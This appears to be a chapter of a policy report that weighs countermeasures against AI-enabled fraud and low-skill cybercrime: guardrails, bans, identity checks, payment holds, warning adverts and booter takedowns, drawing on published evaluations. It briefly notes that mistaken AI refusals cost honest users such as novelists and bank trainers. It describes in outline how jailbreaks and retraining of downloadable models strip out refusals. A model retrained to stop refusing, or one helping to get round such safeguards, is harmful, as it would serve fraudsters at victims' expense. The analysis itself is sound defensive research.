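### Guardrails and account bans

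Forum amateurs lost time to guardrails because jailbreaks were hard to find and soon stopped working. A ban also takes away an offender's account and any subscription attached to it, but this matters little to someone who can get another account cheaply. The man behind the QAnon channel had 73 access keys, so losing one would hardly have slowed him down.

Guardrails mostly miss the affectionate messages used in romance scams, so an AI company could look at the whole account instead. Someone who writes such messages to 40 strangers in five languages is suspicious even if each message is innocent on its own. But the company has to store and analyse private conversations to detect this pattern, and it may also flag a translator who works for a dating site.

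Mistaken refusals and bans also harm honest users. A novelist may want to write a convincing swindler, and a bank's training department may need a realistic phishing email. A mistaken refusal deprives them of one answer, but a mistaken ban can cut them off from a tool they need for work, so a company should require much stronger evidence to ban someone than to refuse a request.

Most of the evidence that guardrails reduce harm comes from forum complaints and from the fall in sexualised Grok images after X's restrictions. The Grok evidence has no comparison group. Hughes and colleagues credit both guardrails and saturation with limiting new forms of harm. Some methods that guardrails appear to have stopped may therefore have been abandoned because they no longer made money.

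### Models that nobody can recall

Downloadable models are the main limit on guardrails. Once someone has saved a model on a private computer, the company that made it can't withdraw it, update its filters, see what the user asks or ban the user. The user can also retrain it. Hughes and colleagues describe Low-Rank Adaptation, a technique that quickly adapts a model to a particular purpose on consumer-grade hardware.

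Retraining a model to stop refusing takes some skill, but only one person has to do it and share the result. Everyone else only has to download it. A company that hosts a chatbot, by contrast, can fix a jailbreak for all users at once, and each of them then has to find a new one.

A beginner still has to install a downloaded model and may need a better computer to run it. Forum members who turned to offline models also found them slower and less capable than hosted ones. For friendly conversation, a downloaded model may already be good enough. The romance-baiting trial used models from 2024 and early 2025, and people can now download models at least as capable, although the largest need more hardware than most homes have. A beginner who wants working code gains more from the strongest hosted models, so guardrails on those still matter.

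Websites that share models can refuse to host versions made for abuse, which makes those versions harder for beginners to find. But copies already downloaded will keep working, so the later steps of the script matter more.

### Account checks and reused scripts

Platforms can ask new users for a phone number, a live picture of their face or an identity document. Beginners on the eWhoring forum complained about such checks, but people can buy accounts that have already passed them, so the checks mostly work by making misuse more expensive. The sellers who weren't among the 50 highest earners reported an average of about $370 in total. If a platform closed a seller's account every week and a replacement cost $10, the seller would spend $200 over 20 weeks, more than half of that average. The same expense would be very small for a scam compound that takes thousands of dollars from one victim.

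Checks also exclude people without documents and expose people with a good reason to hide their names, such as someone escaping a violent partner. Thieves can steal the identity documents a platform stores and may use them to open more false accounts. The evidence that checks work is indirect. Offenders spend money on racks of real phones and discuss using deepfakes to pass the checks, so the checks must hinder them somewhat, but this doesn't show how many give up.

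Once an account is open, a messaging service can compare its messages with known fraud scripts. This mainly hinders beginners who copy a public guide word for word, and barely affects those who ask a chatbot to reword it. Models that follow the order of events, as *SCRIPTMIND* and *PreScam* try to do, are harder to evade because a reworded scam still has to move from friendly contact to a request for money. But these are research systems, and their results don't show how many frauds such a filter would prevent on a real service.

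Scanning private messages is a serious intrusion, and the filter would also flag victims who send a friend the threat they received. A service can reduce the harm from such mistakes by warning the recipient instead of blocking the sender. On encrypted apps, where the company can't read messages, the check would have to run on the user's phone.

### Payments and money mules

Delaying a payment gives the victim time to talk to someone else and the bank time to check the receiving account. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The offender has to keep up the deception for longer, and a beginner with a memorised script is more likely to make a mistake than an experienced fraudster. Delays may also cause honest customers to miss a deadline on a house purchase or an urgent bill.

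In the same month, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to repay most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This gives the receiving bank a strong reason to look for mules among its customers. If a student's account receives £2,000 from fraud victims, for example, the student's bank may have to pay £1,000. The rule does not take money back from an offender who has already moved it.

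Banks will pass some of the cost on to honest customers. Guaranteed refunds may also make some people less careful and tempt others to make false claims. The rules don't cover gift cards, which beginners have often used to get paid, so some offenders may ask for those instead.

Evidence that payment obstacles deter unskilled people comes from booters, sites that people pay to knock a website or an opponent offline. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas et al., 2019) cites a study of what happened after PayPal closed accounts linked to these services. At one booter, vDOS, only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, though the business probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators. This is strong evidence that a small inconvenience can drive away most casual buyers, and it should apply to people who buy AI tools or fraud lessons. It is much weaker evidence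 about victims' payments, because offenders will coach victims through unfamiliar payment methods.

Action against money mules affects the many frauds that depend on them, and AI can't generate mules. A beginner who loses a mule has to find another person with a usable account and trust that person not to keep the money.

To find money mules, banks can look for new accounts that receive payments from several strangers and send the money on at once. But a student who collects rent from housemates can look the same, and a wrongly frozen account can leave someone unable to buy food. In the UK, a single mistake can leave a mule with a fraud marker for six years, which makes it hard to open another account. Some mules thought they were doing a legal job or helping a friend.

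The usual measure of success is the number of arrests. Leclerc and Morgenthaler cite a Europol announcement of 1,803 arrests in one European operation in 2021. Arrest counts measure police activity, but not whether recruiters ran short of mules or fraud fell.

### Warnings to people looking for an attack

Some of the best measurements of how beginners respond to obstacles come from studies of booters, because researchers can count the attacks. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs decoy servers that resemble the ones booters misuse. The decoys record the target of each attack but not who ordered it.

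From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts said that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on UK targets with attacks on American ones. Both were growing in 2017, with trend slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8 while the UK's fell to -0.1. Growth in the UK didn't resume until August, after a pause of seven or eight months. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

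Collier and colleagues call this "a clear and lasting reduction", which is too strong, because attacks stopped increasing but didn't fall. They think the adverts kept new customers away but made little difference to existing ones. Another possible explanation is that a British court sentenced a teenager over vDOS on 19 December 2017, days before the adverts began, although the fall in attacks linked to that case lasted only about three weeks.

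Dutch police tried a similar campaign in early 2021. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, tested four messages in adverts shown to people who searched Google for any of 123 phrases, such as "how to DDoS". (DDoS stands for distributed denial of service, an attack that floods a target with traffic from many computers.) Google rotated the messages but didn't assign them at random, so this was a quasi-experiment. Over 14 weeks, Google showed the adverts 71,475 times and people clicked on them 4,457 times (6.2%). The table gives the click rates for adverts in the top row of the search results.

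| Approach | Main line of the advert, in translation | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | 9.3% |
| Deterrent | A DDoS attack is illegal | 7.6% |
| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | 5.4% |

The social message drew significantly more clicks than the legal warning. But clicks are a poor measure of prevention, because someone can read that an attack is illegal, and so receive the whole message, without clicking. About 85% of those who clicked left the next page immediately. Searches also jumped on the day of a large attack in the Netherlands, so some people who saw the adverts had probably just heard about the attack in the news.

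*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) used attack counts to evaluate seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. It compared changes in each country with changes in similar countries that had no campaign. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks rose by about 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns and fell by about 36% during the Portuguese one.

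These results don't rule out a benefit. Each comparison used only three or four other countries, so even an estimated 27% fall in Denmark wasn't statistically significant. Google also shut down the Norwegian campaign early for supposedly breaking its rules. But the results make the British success look less repeatable. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that the National Crime Agency was also visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops, which may explain part of that success. In the campaign's first month, Google showed the British adverts about 12,700 times and people clicked 517 times. So few clicks probably couldn't stop a national trend unless each new customer would have ordered a lot of attacks.

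### Closing the services

Police have also gone after the suppliers. The table gives estimates by Collier and colleagues for 2016 to 2018 and by Vu and colleagues for 2022 and 2023.

| Date | Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A large hacking forum closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | Court sentences a teenager over vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
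| April 2018 | Police close Webstresser, the largest booter | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018 | Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | FBI seizes 15 web addresses; three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | Police seize 49 web addresses | −20% to −40% | At most 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | Police seize 13 more | No significant change | None |

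The longest effect came after a forum closed the section where beginners found and compared booters. That supports removing public instruction, but arrests over two booters came in the same weeks, so the effect can't be attributed to the closure alone.

Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks dropped below the expected level, then matched those periods to events such as arrests and court cases. There were many such events, so some matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, for example, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge, while they fell in the United States and Germany.

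Vu and colleagues had better data on the later seizures. Police redirected the seized web addresses to a page the researchers ran, which let the researchers see who was still trying to visit. They combined data on these visits with data from two sets of decoy servers, a security company's records and the booters' own published totals. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In the second round of seizures, all 11 came back, typically within two days. The returning sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, even though most had nearly the same name.

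The number of attacks recovered anyway. The two largest booters survived both rounds, and new services appeared. Attack numbers often drop around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat the 20–40% drop as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. They suggest that seizures may drive out only the less committed suppliers, which would explain why every booter seized in the second round came back. Some operators who left in the first round advertised their source code or looked for freelance programming work.

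Most booter customers seem to have been unskilled. Three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited only one of them, and hardly any visitors hid their location. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned people after they registered. These attracted about 7,000 visits over two months but were mostly inactive after a week. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that the fake sites were also meant to make customers suspicious of real booters. Forum members did warn each other about the fake sites, and they no longer commonly described booters as legal.

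### Would this work against AI-enabled fraud?

Booters may be unusually easy to disrupt. Collier and colleagues call successful intervention "unusual" in slides about their study. They cite research on online drug markets, where one large police operation reduced the number of active dealers for only about two months and a severe, well-publicised sentence seems to have increased sales.

Booter customers also tend to believe wrongly that the attacks are legal or that nobody minds, which an advert can correct in one line. Warnings are less promising for romance fraud, because fraudsters know their victims wouldn't agree to the deception and may need the money badly enough to ignore a warning. They are more promising for money muling, where adverts that called it legal attracted about as many clicks as adverts that promised large sums. They may also work on people who send shops faked photographs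 of damaged goods and think of it as just a trick.

Warnings also have to reach people at the right moment. Someone who searches for a free booter has made their intention fairly clear, but most people who search for voice cloning have a harmless reason. Many learners never search, because a video or a relative shows them the method. British police can also visit a teenager in the UK far more easily than a fraudster in Nigeria.

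Seizing a service works only against offenders who need that particular service. Someone who uses an ordinary chatbot and a saved script has no criminal supplier for police to close, and someone with a downloaded model doesn't even need the chatbot. Scam compounds rely more on specialist suppliers, such as the 13-product suite that shut down after hackers attacked it. But they can afford replacements, and a few weeks' interruption matters less to a scam that takes months.

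The results should transfer best to nudify sites. Their customers, like those of booters, have little skill, pay small amounts, search for the service by name and may not realise that they are breaking the law. Police could run adverts on those searches in some regions and not others, then compare visits to the leading sites. A fall in visits would be quicker to detect than a fall in romance fraud, which victims may take months to report, but visit counts would leave out people who make the pictures on their own computers.
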